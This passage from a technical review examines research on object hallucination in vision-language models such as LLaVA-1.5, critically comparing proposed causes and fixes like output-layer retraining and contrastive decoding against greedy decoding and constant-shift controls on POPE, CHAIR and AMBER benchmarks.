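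Che and colleagues also replaced the chosen tokens with other content instead of zeros. This removed 61% to 67% of the hallucinated objects, compared with 74% for zeros. The experiments lack the random-component control, which would remove the same number of tokens from random positions. The test included only images on which LLaVA had hallucinated, so almost any disturbance might make some of the objects disappear.

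On POPE, EAZY raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 81.4% to 85.0%, but beam search alone reached 84.7%. The greedy baseline, 81.38% before rounding, also equals the average of the three accuracies that Ren and colleagues report for random sampling, so it may not come from greedy decoding.

To find out which module was responsible, Che and colleagues erased the same positions at three stages. CHAIRs was 39.0% when they erased patches of the original picture, 40.4% when they erased the encoder's output and 38.8% when they erased the projected tokens. They conclude that the problem comes from the image rather than the encoder or the projector. But if a model mistakes a papaya for an apple, erasing the papaya from the picture removes the error whichever module caused it. The result shows that the misleading information stays in roughly the same place from the picture to the language model,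 but it doesn't show that the modules handle that information correctly.

They also estimate that visual bias causes 80% of hallucinations and the language prior only 8.6%. When they added heavy noise to the images, only 20% of the hallucinated objects remained, and EAZY could not remove 43% of those, which gives 0.20 × 0.43 = 8.6%. But the effect of the language prior also depends on the image. If noise hides a plate of food, the model no longer writes "a plate of food", so that phrase can't lead it to add the fork that usually goes with it. The method would count that fork as a visual error. The noise also made the captions shorter, which removes more objects. The 80% estimate is therefore probably too high.

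*Image Tokens Matter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in models that turn pictures into discrete codes. Hallucinated objects correlated most with codes that were absent from the image but often occur with the codes that were present. Learned co-occurrence may therefore already affect the visual codes in such models, which makes it hard to tell a visual error from the effect of a prior.

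### Retraining the output layer

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the fault to the output layer, the matrix that produces the logits. Its benchmark, POPEv2, uses 500 COCO images that many models saw in training. Each image has a copy in which a black rectangle covers one object, and the model must identify whether the object is present in each version.

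LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized 95.4% of the visible objects but also reported 51% of the masked ones as present. It did better on similar images it had not seen in training, so Li and colleagues call this a training bias. Some of the wrong answers are understandable, because the rest of the image can be good evidence of what is masked, as when a leash leads to a blacked-out dog.

Li and colleagues looked for the source of the error by training simple classifiers to detect dogs from vectors taken at several stages of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 7,000 ordinary images for training and validation, and tested the classifiers on 177 images in which the dog was masked. The classifiers were about 95% accurate or better at every stage, including the last layer, but the model's own answers were right only 80.8% of the time. They conclude that the hidden states contain the correct answer but the output layer does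 not produce it.

This conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The correct answer for all 177 test images is "no", so a classifier biased towards "no" would score well. The classifiers also average the vectors of many tokens, while the output layer receives only the hidden state of the last one. The information may have been present in other tokens' vectors without reaching the last token, which would be a failure of attention. The test also covers only one kind of object.

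The fix, Obliviate, retrains only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters. The model writes new captions for its training images, and a program picks out the phrases that contain hallucinated objects. Training then makes these phrases less probable while preserving correct answers:

loss = −Σ log p(correct text) + α·Σ log p(hallucinated phrase)

The table gives the results on POPEv2, with the share of recognized objects calculated from the published scores.

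| Model | Visible objects recognized | "Yes" for masked objects | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95% → 82% | 51% → 16% | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 93% → 86% | 34% → 20% | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94% → 92% | 34% → 30% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88% → 92% | 6% → 8% | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 92% | 22% → 10% | 2.5 → 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 95% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 2.0 → 2.3 |

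Much of the gain again comes from models answering "no" more often, most clearly in the LLaVA models. But the larger Qwen2-VL models got somewhat better at telling visible objects from masked ones. A run on LLaVA-1.5-7B with about a fifth of the training data worked better than the main run, with about 91% of visible objects recognized and 18% false "yes" answers, so the method can do more than make a model less willing to answer "yes".

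The share of captions containing a hallucination fell from 46.7% to 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It hardly changed for the newer models (15.7% to 15.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 15.4% to 15.2% for the 72-billion-parameter version).

Obliviate reuses images and captions from LLaVA's training set, but it still adds training and a new signal about which objects are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compared it with other ways of training LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The unchanged model had an F1 of 81.9 on POPEv2. Obliviate raised this to 83.4, while training all the weights lowered it to 80.4 and a LoRA adapter lowered it to 77.6. More training is thus not enough by itself, and restricting it to the output layer seems to do less damage. This makes the output layer a convenient place for a repair, but the error may start earlier, because a change to the last step can compensate for mistakes in previous ones.

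### Can the diagnoses all be true?

| Study | Part blamed | Is the architecture kept? | Could extra training explain the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Encoder | Yes, with a retrained encoder | Yes |
| Jing and colleagues | Encoder and projector | Yes, with retrained parts | Yes for the encoder; no new data for the projector |
| Shang and colleagues | Projector | No, it adds a detector | Only a small part of it |
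| Ren and colleagues | Language prior | Yes | No |
| Che and colleagues | Misleading image tokens | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Output layer | Yes, with a retrained output layer | Not by itself |

Several of these diagnoses are compatible because a hallucination can have more than one necessary cause. Suppose a model names an object when its score exceeds 2, and "apple" gets 1.2 from a papaya in the image that looks like an apple and another 1.2 from the language prior that fruit stands have apples. Removing either contribution lowers the score to 1.2, so the model no longer names an apple. Since either change prevents the error, a study that removes the image tokens would attribute it to vision, while one that subtracts the language prior would attribute it to language. The shares of errors attributed to each cause could therefore add up to more than 100%.

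The studies also examine different errors. Most of the wrong answers behind Ren and colleagues' conclusion are missed objects, while Che and colleagues study objects invented in captions, and Li and colleagues study objects hidden behind a rectangle. A model could miss small objects because of its encoder and invent others because of its language prior.

The claims about the *main* cause cannot all be true, however. If 80% of hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's captions depended on visual bias alone, they could not also come mainly from the language prior. The projector is the least likely cause, since it preserved almost all of the information in the image vectors in Jing and colleagues' tests, and training it to align better with text barely affected object hallucination. The encoder makes mistakes, but greatly improving CLIP's score on its own test reduced hallucinated captions by only 1.4 points.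 This suggests that much of the problem in LLaVA-1.5's captions lies in how the language model uses the image vectors, although a better test of the encoder might reveal errors that caption matching misses.

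## Contrastive decoding tested against simpler controls

Contrastive decoding adjusts the logits just before the model picks a word, without changing its weights or hidden states. He and colleagues still count decoding changes as component-level fixes, and PAI, CAI and NoLan all include a version of contrastive decoding. Researchers have tested it against stricter controls than any other fix in this field, including random noise and a constant added to every answer.

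### How the correction works

At each step, the program runs the model twice, once normally and once with an input or a forward pass that it has distorted to encourage hallucination. It then raises the words that the normal run favours more than the distorted run does:

new logit = normal logit + α·(normal logit − distorted logit), usually with α = 1

Suppose "frisbee" has a logit of 5.5 in the normal run and 5 in the distorted one, while "dog" has 5 and 2. The new logits are 6 for "frisbee" and 8 for "dog", so the model now writes "dog". This works only because the distortion lowered "dog" more than "frisbee". If it had lowered "frisbee" to 1, the new logit for "frisbee" would be 10, and the correction would have strengthened the hallucination.

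The subtraction can also promote nonsense words that happen to score very low in the distorted run. To prevent this, the methods add a plausibility constraint, which keeps a word w only if its probability in the normal run is high enough:

p(w) ≥ β·(probability of the most probable word), usually with β = 0.1

The three best-known methods differ in how they produce the distorted run:

- VCD (visual contrastive decoding) adds random noise to the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, show a picture of a black banana for which "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, and the model favours "yellow" and "green".
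- ICD, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, for example that the model is "a confused objects detector".
- SID, from *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), discards most image tokens after the early layers and keeps those that receive the least attention.

### VCD's original gains

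Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's COCO images from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random split, from 81.9% to 85.4% on the popular split and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. The baseline in these comparisons sampled its answers. Their supplement reports a greedy baseline for the random split, where VCD raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 88.5%.

The precision and recall for that greedy test show that Leng and colleagues' model recognized 85% of the present objects with VCD, up from 76%. But it also hallucinated objects more than three times as often, with false "yes" answers rising from 2.1% to 7.6%. Although accuracy rose, the model's d′, which measures how well it separates present from absent objects, fell from 2.75 to 2.45.

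Results in the supplement also hint that the plausibility constraint matters more than the contrast. On four MME tasks related to hallucination, LLaVA-1.5 scored about 565 without VCD and 577 with VCD but no constraint, a difference well within the variation between runs. The score rose to 592 with β = 0.1 and to 635 with β = 0.5. When α varied from 0.25 to 1, the score ranged only from 578 to 592.

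### More "yes" answers and less random sampling

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute the POPE gains to two factors unrelated to better object recognition. One is a general shift towards "yes". With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to only 39% of the questions on the random split, where "yes" is correct for half. VCD increases this to 46%, which raises accuracy. On the adversarial split for GQA, another image collection, the model already answers "yes" 54% of the time. VCD increases that to 63%, and accuracy falls from 80.9% to 78.0%.

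The shift happens because the noise added to the image hides objects from the model, whereas the method's designers intended it to make the model invent them. With a noised image, the model tends to answer "no", so subtracting that run's output scores pushes the final answer toward "yes". Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a picture in which LLaVA counts four uncut fruits. As they add noise, the count drops to three, two and finally zero.

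Yin and colleagues built two deliberately crude methods to test whether a push towards "yes" is enough. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on COCO with greedy decoding. The last three columns follow from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

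| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Present objects recognized | False "yes", random | False "yes", adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.1% | 83.6% | 76% | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 81.9% | 85% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| SID | 87.9% | 82.3% | 80% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| "Yes" prompt | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| "Yes" when close | 89.6% | 83.6% | 84% | 4.6% | 16.5% |

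Turning close calls into "yes" did better than VCD on both splits. The model gave fewer false "yes" answers than with VCD and recognized almost as many objects. VCD more than doubled the hallucination rate on the adversarial split.

The other factor is the plausibility constraint, which removes much of the randomness from sampling. In one example, LLaVA is asked about a phone that is not in the picture and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, a word needs at least a tenth of the top word's probability, which here is 9.12%. The constraint therefore removes "yes", and the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

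Yin and colleagues therefore sampled with the constraint but without contrast. On COCO, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4% on the random split, from 82.4% to 84.1% on the popular split and from 80.2% to 81.8% on the adversarial split. ICD scored the same on all three, so its misleading instruction had no measurable effect.

VCD scored 87.8% on the random split, compared with 87.1% for greedy decoding without any correction. On the adversarial split it scored 81.1%, compared with 83.6%, and both methods scored 85.8% on the remaining split. The constraint explains less than half of VCD's gain on the random split, so Yin and colleagues overstate its effect when they say it accounts for nearly all the gains. The shift towards "yes" can explain the rest, since it helps on the random split and hurts on the adversarial one.

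Contrastive decoding made the model worse on benchmarks where a push towards "yes" doesn't help. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and the cognition score from 350 to 295. CHAIRs rose from 21.6% to 25.4%. SID caused losses of similar size.

### Replacing the correction with a constant

Bendre and colleagues examined whether the correction depends on whether the model is hallucinating. They put POPE's 9,000 COCO questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how far "yes" was ahead of "no":

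margin = logit("yes") − logit("no")

shift = margin in the normal run − margin in the distorted run

With α = 1, contrastive decoding adds the shift to the normal margin. The unchanged model wrongly answered "yes" to 257 questions about absent objects and correctly answered "yes" to 3,453 about present ones. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone.

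VCD's shift hardly distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones. When Bendre and colleagues ranked the answers by how far VCD pushed them towards "no", the AUROC was 0.523, where chance is 0.5. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", by 3.3 logits on average, compared with 3.6 for the correct ones.

The model contains the information a selective correction would need. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 8 predicted whether the object was present with an AUROC of 0.958. But the distorted run also retains much of this information, so the subtraction partly cancels it. Bendre and colleagues constructed a selective correction from a classifier's estimates to check that their test could detect one, and this correction reached an AUROC of 0.885.

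ICD and SID did somewhat better, at 0.639 and 0.691. ICD's average shift was −0.17 for hallucinated answers and −0.06 for correct ones, too small to change many answers when the median margin is 3.16. SID pushed both kinds of answer towards "yes", hallucinated answers by 1.6 and correct ones by 3.1.

They then replaced each method's shift with a single number for all questions, so the shift no longer depended on the image. In the last column of the table, that number is the method's average shift.

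| Method | Greedy decoding | With contrastive correction | With the average shift on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% |

For VCD and SID, the constant did better than the real correction. The best constant for VCD's runs, +0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy.

A few invented margins for the park photograph show how a constant can improve accuracy without any information about the picture.

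| Object | In the picture? | Margin | Margin + 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Bench | yes | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Book | yes | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottle | yes | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Frisbee | no | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Handbag | no | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Chair | no | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Giraffe | no | −3.5 | −2.7 |

The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive, so it starts with five correct answers out of eight. Adding 0.8 to every margin correctly changes the answers for the book and the bottle to "yes" and raises the total to seven. The model still hallucinates the frisbee, with a larger margin than before. Adding 1.5 would also make the model wrongly report a handbag, which would lower the total to six.

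On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B similarly missed 23% of the present objects but gave false "yes" answers for only 5.7% of the absent ones, so a small shift towards "yes" corrects more answers than it makes wrong. VCD shifted the answers too far, raising false "yes" answers to about 13%.

Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant using the correct answers to the same questions, an advantage that VCD doesn't have. This should matter little, because it is hard to overfit one number to 9,000 questions, and VCD's average shift, which doesn't use the answers, also did better than VCD. They didn't combine each correction with its own best constant, though. SID's shift carries some information about which answers are wrong, and a better threshold might reveal it.

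### Replacing the correction with noise

For captions, Bendre and colleagues tested three models on 500 COCO images. The table shows CHAIRs. All methods except greedy decoding use sampling, and the constraint uses β = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
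| Constraint without contrast | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest CHAIRs score on every model. On the two newer models, the constraint alone scored within a point of greedy decoding, and adding VCD's or SID's contrast raised the score by four to six points. The comparison leaves out object recall and caption length, but users can try greedy decoding without running the model a second time.

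On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bendre and colleagues also kept the constraint but replaced the correction with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. CHAIRs was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID. Both scores are within the margin of error of the constraint alone, so the noise probably did not help. But CHAIRs was almost six points lower with noise than with VCD, which is evidence that VCD's correction carries no useful information about absent objects.

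VCD raised the logits of 66.5% of the hallucinated object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and 61.1% of the real ones. This comparison is biased because a word is more likely to appear in the caption if VCD raised its logit. A broader analysis of the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step reduces this bias. In that analysis, VCD's average correction was nearly the same for real and hallucinated objects in all three models.

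SID looks better in that analysis than Bendre and colleagues suggest. They emphasize that it mostly moves real and hallucinated objects in the same direction, but it can still favour real objects by raising them more. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised real objects by 0.57 on average and hallucinated ones by 0.23, and the difference also favoured real objects in the other two models. SID's correction therefore seems to contain some useful information, though not enough to do better than greedy decoding.

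### Removing the image instead of adding noise

*BTS* (Shin, November 2026) compared two kinds of distorted run with the same greedy baseline. One uses a noised image, as in VCD, and the other uses no image, as in NoLan and M3ID (covered in a later section). The LLaVA-1.5-7B tests used 2,400 questions per POPE split.

| Split | Greedy decoding | Noised image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.17% | 87.50% | 88.42% |
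| Popular | 86.29% | 84.54% | 86.92% |
| Adversarial | 83.58% | 80.71% | 84.50% |

Subtracting the run without an image corrected 38 wrong answers on the adversarial split and made 16 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). It reduced false "yes" answers from 141 to 125 and missed objects from 253 to 247, so a general shift toward "yes" or "no" doesn't explain the gain. Subtracting the run with a noised image instead raised false "yes" answers to 220.

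The comparison between the two is slightly uneven. Shin used separate questions to tune the settings for the version without an image but did not tune the noised version. The noised version also uses less noise than VCD's original POPE tests did and does not exactly reproduce VCD.

Removing the image produces a real gain on this model, but of less than one point. Since NoLan-Plus uses nearly the same correction, most of its larger gain over a sampled baseline probably came from making the sampling less random. The effect also varies between models. On LLaVA-NeXT, every answer that changed went from "no" to "yes", and false "yes" answers increased on all three splits.

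The effect is small partly because the correction can change a greedy answer only if another word passes the plausibility constraint and gains enough to become the most probable. If "no" has a probability of 80% and "yes" has 15%, "yes" must gain more than ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67 logits relative to "no". If "yes" has only 5%, the constraint excludes it, so no value of α can change the answer.

For captions, Shin used 500 COCO images and greedy decoding. A fourth version applies the correction only to content words whose probability the image had lowered.

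| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.4% | 25.7% | 79.1% | 83.6 |
| Noised image | 52.6% | 26.0% | 78.4% | 82.6 |
| No image | 54.8% | 28.2% | 78.8% | 69.8 |
| No image, selected words | 52.8% | 27.7% | 80.2% | 81.3 |

None of the corrections reduced hallucination. The differences in CHAIRs could be due to chance, but the increases in CHAIRi for the two versions without an image were statistically significant. The version that corrects every word did worse even though its captions were 16% shorter, which would normally lower both scores.

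Shin suggests that the run without an image stops being a pure language prior as the caption grows, because its input includes the text the model has already written from the picture. After "a woman sits on a park bench with a dog on a", that run also predicts "leash", so the correction penalizes "leash" even if the picture shows one. Shin did not test this explanation, but it fits the results, in which the correction helped a little on short answers but not on long captions.

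### Evidence in favour of contrastive decoding

*Beyond Tokens*, an August 2026 survey of decoding methods, still cites work on contrastive decoding as having shown that the method is effective against object hallucination in vision-language models.

*Self-Introspective Decoding*, the original SID paper, reports that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 88.8% with greedy decoding to 89.5% with SID on the random split, and from 79.1% to 83.2% on the adversarial split. But the accuracy and F1 scores imply that the model with SID recognized about 91% of the present objects on the random split and only 77% on the adversarial one. These rates should match because both splits ask the same questions about present objects, so the large adversarial gain is doubtful. Yin and colleagues found a loss of 1.3 points on the adversarial split.

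Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, offer a partial defence. They agree that the plausibility constraint and a bias towards "yes" distort the usual benchmarks, so they measured the correction directly. For 2,000 COCO images, they asked which of five objects was visible and compared how far the correction raised each option:

advantage = rise for the present object − average rise for the absent objects

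They also tested AvisC, whose distorted run keeps only the image tokens with unusually high attention. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which got 71.1% of the questions right without a correction.

| Method | Average advantage | Questions with a positive advantage | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
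| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

This confirms the negative finding on VCD but suggests that the other three methods usually favour the object that is present. That doesn't hold for every model, since ICD favoured the present object in only 5.6% of questions on InstructBLIP-13B.

The correction may also produce a positive advantage without supplying new information. As with NoLan, the subtraction may just widen a lead that the object in the image already had, which helps random sampling but changes no greedy answer. SID and AvisC keep opposite kinds of image tokens, yet both improved accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that any weakened view of the image would work. Chen and colleagues sampled all the answers and did not include a greedy baseline, so their accuracy figures can't rule out that the subtraction only widened existing leads.

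In their POPE results, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0%. Chen and colleagues consider this a genuine improvement because both changes are in the right direction. But in the study by Bendre and colleagues, the same model with greedy decoding recognized 76.7% of present objects and gave 5.7% false "yes" answers on the same benchmark. The wording of the questions may differ between the studies, but greedy decoding alone appears to do at least as well as AvisC.

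Results on AMBER captions are mixed. ICD lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 46.4% to 40.2%, and SID lowered it to 39.0%, while both covered slightly more of the objects in the image. AvisC, which had the largest advantage on the five-option questions, raised the share to 48.0%. The baseline again used sampling, so the gains for ICD and SID may not hold against greedy decoding.

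Chen and colleagues also found that all five contrastive decoding methods they tested for changes in style made captions more descriptive, with more adjectives, numbers and spatial terms. In a separate experiment on 120 images, they had the model continue either a neutral text or a descriptive one that mentioned no additional objects. With continuations of equal length, CHAIRs was 20.0% after the neutral text and 31.7% after the descriptive one. A change in style can therefore raise hallucination even if contrastive decoding has no direct effect on object words.

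### How far the verdict extends

The evidence against VCD is strong for LLaVA-1.5, where three groups found that it did worse than greedy decoding in captions or on the harder POPE questions. There is less evidence for other models. Bendre and colleagues' analysis of layers and margins covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, and their caption scores for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 don't include ICD. The evidence also doesn't rule out every choice of distorted run, since removing the image brought a small gain on yes/no questions.

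This conclusion also doesn't necessarily apply to edits of attention heads or weights. Those edits change how the model forms its hidden states, whereas contrastive decoding combines the outputs of two finished runs. BRACS reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions even with greedy decoding, so the decoding rule can't explain its gain.

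## Six methods retested on three unchanged models

Papers that introduce a component-level fix usually compare it with older methods, using a baseline and settings that its developers chose. In September 2026, Fazli and colleagues ran the same tests on six published methods and also measured what the captions left out. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, without retraining them.

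Two of the methods, VCD (with a noised image) and M3ID (with no image), are forms of contrastive decoding. A third, AGLA, adds a masked view of the image. The other three are newer.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) introduced CAAC (confidence-aware attention calibration). CAAC evens out the model's attention over the image, using a blank picture to find positions that attract attention whatever the image shows. When the most probable next word has a probability p below 25%, CAAC also multiplies the raw attention scores of the image tokens by 1.5 − 0.5·p.

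The same three researchers introduced CEI (context embedding injection) in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026). CEI saves the vector from which the model picks its first word and mixes it into the hidden state of layer 10 at every later step. It mixes the vector in more strongly when the model's layers are slow to settle on their final candidates for the next word, which happened more often with hallucinated words.

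*AFTER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads' outputs when the model receives an image with their outputs when it receives a correct written description instead. The method adds the average difference to the output of 64 heads, with an adjustment that a small trained network calculates for each question.

CAAC's formula may be flawed. Jana and colleagues found that the raw image scores in LLaVA-1.5 are often negative. Multiplying a score of −5 by 1.4 gives −7, which lowers attention to that token. If the code follows the published formula, CAAC may often do the opposite of what its developers intended.

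### Fewer hallucinations, fewer objects

Fazli and colleagues had each model describe 500 COCO images and AMBER's 1,004 images, with a cap of 512 tokens per description. The unchanged models used greedy decoding. The first table gives CHAIRs and object recall on COCO, in percent.

| CHAIRs / recall | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
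| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

The second gives the corresponding AMBER scores, Hal and Cover.

| Hal / Cover | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
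|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3 / 61.1 | 31.3 / 48.7 | 38.2 / 54.1 |
| VCD | 59.2 / 63.6 | 44.0 / 51.0 | 43.1 / 54.3 |
| M3ID | 61.3 / 60.4 | 43.5 / 56.9 | 46.2 / 51.1 |
| AGLA | 50.3 / 59.9 | 36.7 / 51.0 | 35.1 / 54.0 |
| CAAC | 48.2 / 60.5 | 23.0 / 48.3 | 34.4 / 51.6 |
| CEI | 51.1 / 60.7 | 25.7 / 47.3 | 29.4 / 51.8 |
| AFTER | 35.6 / 58.7 | 30.3 / 51.4 | 27.6 / 51.9 |

On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and informativeness tended to fall together (r = 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall, r = 0.70 between Hal and Cover). Fazli and colleagues conclude that the methods often lower hallucination scores through risk suppression, meaning the model makes fewer claims about the image.

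Each correlation uses only seven points, one for the unchanged model and one for each method. With so few, r must exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither value does. Leaving out VCD lowers the CHAIR correlation to 0.47, and leaving out AFTER does the same to the AMBER correlation. Results on the other two models give some support. The CHAIR correlation is 0.90 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 on InstructBLIP, while the AMBER correlation is 0.77 on LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 on InstructBLIP.

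Methods that increase hallucination also contribute to these correlations. VCD and M3ID raised CHAIRs and Hal on all three models, which Fazli and colleagues attribute to wordier descriptions. In InstructBLIP's COCO captions, both methods also lowered recall, so the extra hallucinations came without more correct detail.

Even with a positive correlation, a method can remove a larger share of hallucinated objects than of real ones. With CEI, LLaVA-1.5's recall fell from 79.6% to 68.6%, a relative loss of 14%, while CHAIRi fell from 14.8% to 9.5%. The number of hallucinated mentions for each correct one, CHAIRi / (1 − CHAIRi), therefore fell from 0.174 to 0.105. If the model repeats objects about as often as before, CEI cut hallucinated mentions by roughly half, a much larger reduction than the 14% loss in recall.

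However, a simpler change might do as well, since lowering the token cap alone also reduced CHAIRs in the tests by Sandhu and colleagues. To show that CEI is better than stopping captions early, a test would have to shorten the unchanged model's captions until their recall matched CEI's, then compare hallucination. The retest does not include this control.

### Did any method reach the ideal region?

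According to the retest's main text, no method reached the ideal region, where hallucination falls and recall or Cover rises. But the published scores contain two exceptions among the 36 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

CAAC lowered LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIRs from 33.0% to 30.0% and raised its recall from 64.7% to 64.8%. On AMBER, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised its Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%. The appendix describes the AFTER result as a possible exception. Both reductions in hallucination are so small that they could be due to chance, so the statement is not strictly true, but it is close.

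According to the main text, CAAC and CEI also preserved recall while reducing hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT. With CEI, recall was almost unchanged at 64.5% and CHAIRs fell by 2.4 points, but captions became 19% shorter and CHAIRi rose from 9.1% to 9.8%. A larger share of the objects the model named was therefore wrong, so it is doubtful that CEI reduced hallucination on this model. The evidence for CAAC is slightly better, since its CHAIRi fell to 8.7%.

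Both methods come from the group that ran the retest. On the other two models, they lost between 3 and 11 points of recall, and CEI's loss on LLaVA-1.5 was the largest in the COCO results. The group acknowledges this in the appendix and attributes both methods' gains on LLaVA-1.5 entirely to risk suppression. The fall in CHAIRi suggests that risk suppression does not explain all of the gains.

### Different baselines and settings

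The retest makes it possible to compare three of the methods' original results with new ones on the same models.

| Method and model | Measure | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAC, LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIRs | 55.2% → 39.2% | 46.6% → 38.2% |
| CAAC, LLaVA-1.5 | Object recall | 73.8% → 73.9% | 79.6% → 74.4% |
| CAAC, LLaVA-1.5 | Hal | 48.1% → 24.8% | 31.3% → 23.0% |
| CEI, LLaVA-1.5 | Hal | 48.1% → 25.0% | 31.3% → 25.7% |
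| CEI, LLaVA-NeXT | CHAIRs | 33.0% → 26.4% | 33.0% → 30.6% |
| AFTER, LLaVA-1.5 | Hal | 31.6% → 20.5% | 31.3% → 30.3% |
| AFTER, InstructBLIP | Hal | 35.4% → 25.1% | 38.2% → 27.6% |

CAAC's scores on LLaVA-1.5 barely changed between the two tests, but the baseline improved. In the retest, the unchanged model hallucinated less and named more of the objects in the image, so CAAC's recall, which had looked about equal to the baseline's, was now five points lower. The original baseline resembles the results that other groups obtained by sampling words at random. If the baseline did use sampling, switching to greedy decoding would by itself improve recall and account for about half of CAAC's gain in CHAIRs. It would also account for more than two thirds of the gain on AMBER for both CAAC and CEI.

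Fazli and colleagues already acknowledged in 2025 that CAAC might lower recall and shorten captions. They argued that accuracy matters more than detail in safety-critical uses. That preference is reasonable, but users still need to know how much detail they give up.

AFTER's gain on InstructBLIP held up in the retest, but its gain on LLaVA-1.5 almost disappeared. A different baseline can't explain this, because the unchanged models scored about the same in both tests. One known difference is that Wang and colleagues calculated the steering direction from 500 COCO training images, while the retest selected the heads and trained the small network on AMBER. Because AMBER is also one of the test benchmarks, AFTER's large drop in Hal on LLaVA-NeXT may overstate how well the method works.

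Fazli and colleagues otherwise kept to published default settings, as most users would, but these favor some methods over others. CEI had been tuned separately for each of the three models, while AFTER had never been tested on LLaVA-NeXT by its developers. For M3ID, the retest used a correction strength from CAAC's code that differs from the one in the M3ID paper. AGLA's code samples words at random by default, which puts it at a disadvantage against a greedy baseline. Its CHAIRs score of 55.2% on LLaVA-1.5 is close to what sampling gives without any fix.

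The retest therefore doesn't confirm AGLA's original gains, but it doesn't clearly refute them either. The three models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Fazli and colleagues caution that larger or newer models may respond differently.

### Length or context?

Shorter captions explain only part of the lost recall. CAAC shortened captions by 8% to 12%. But with CEI, InstructBLIP's recall fell by 6.5 points while the length of its captions almost didn't change (102 and 103 tokens). With AFTER, LLaVA-NeXT's captions grew from 173 to 216 tokens but named fewer real objects.

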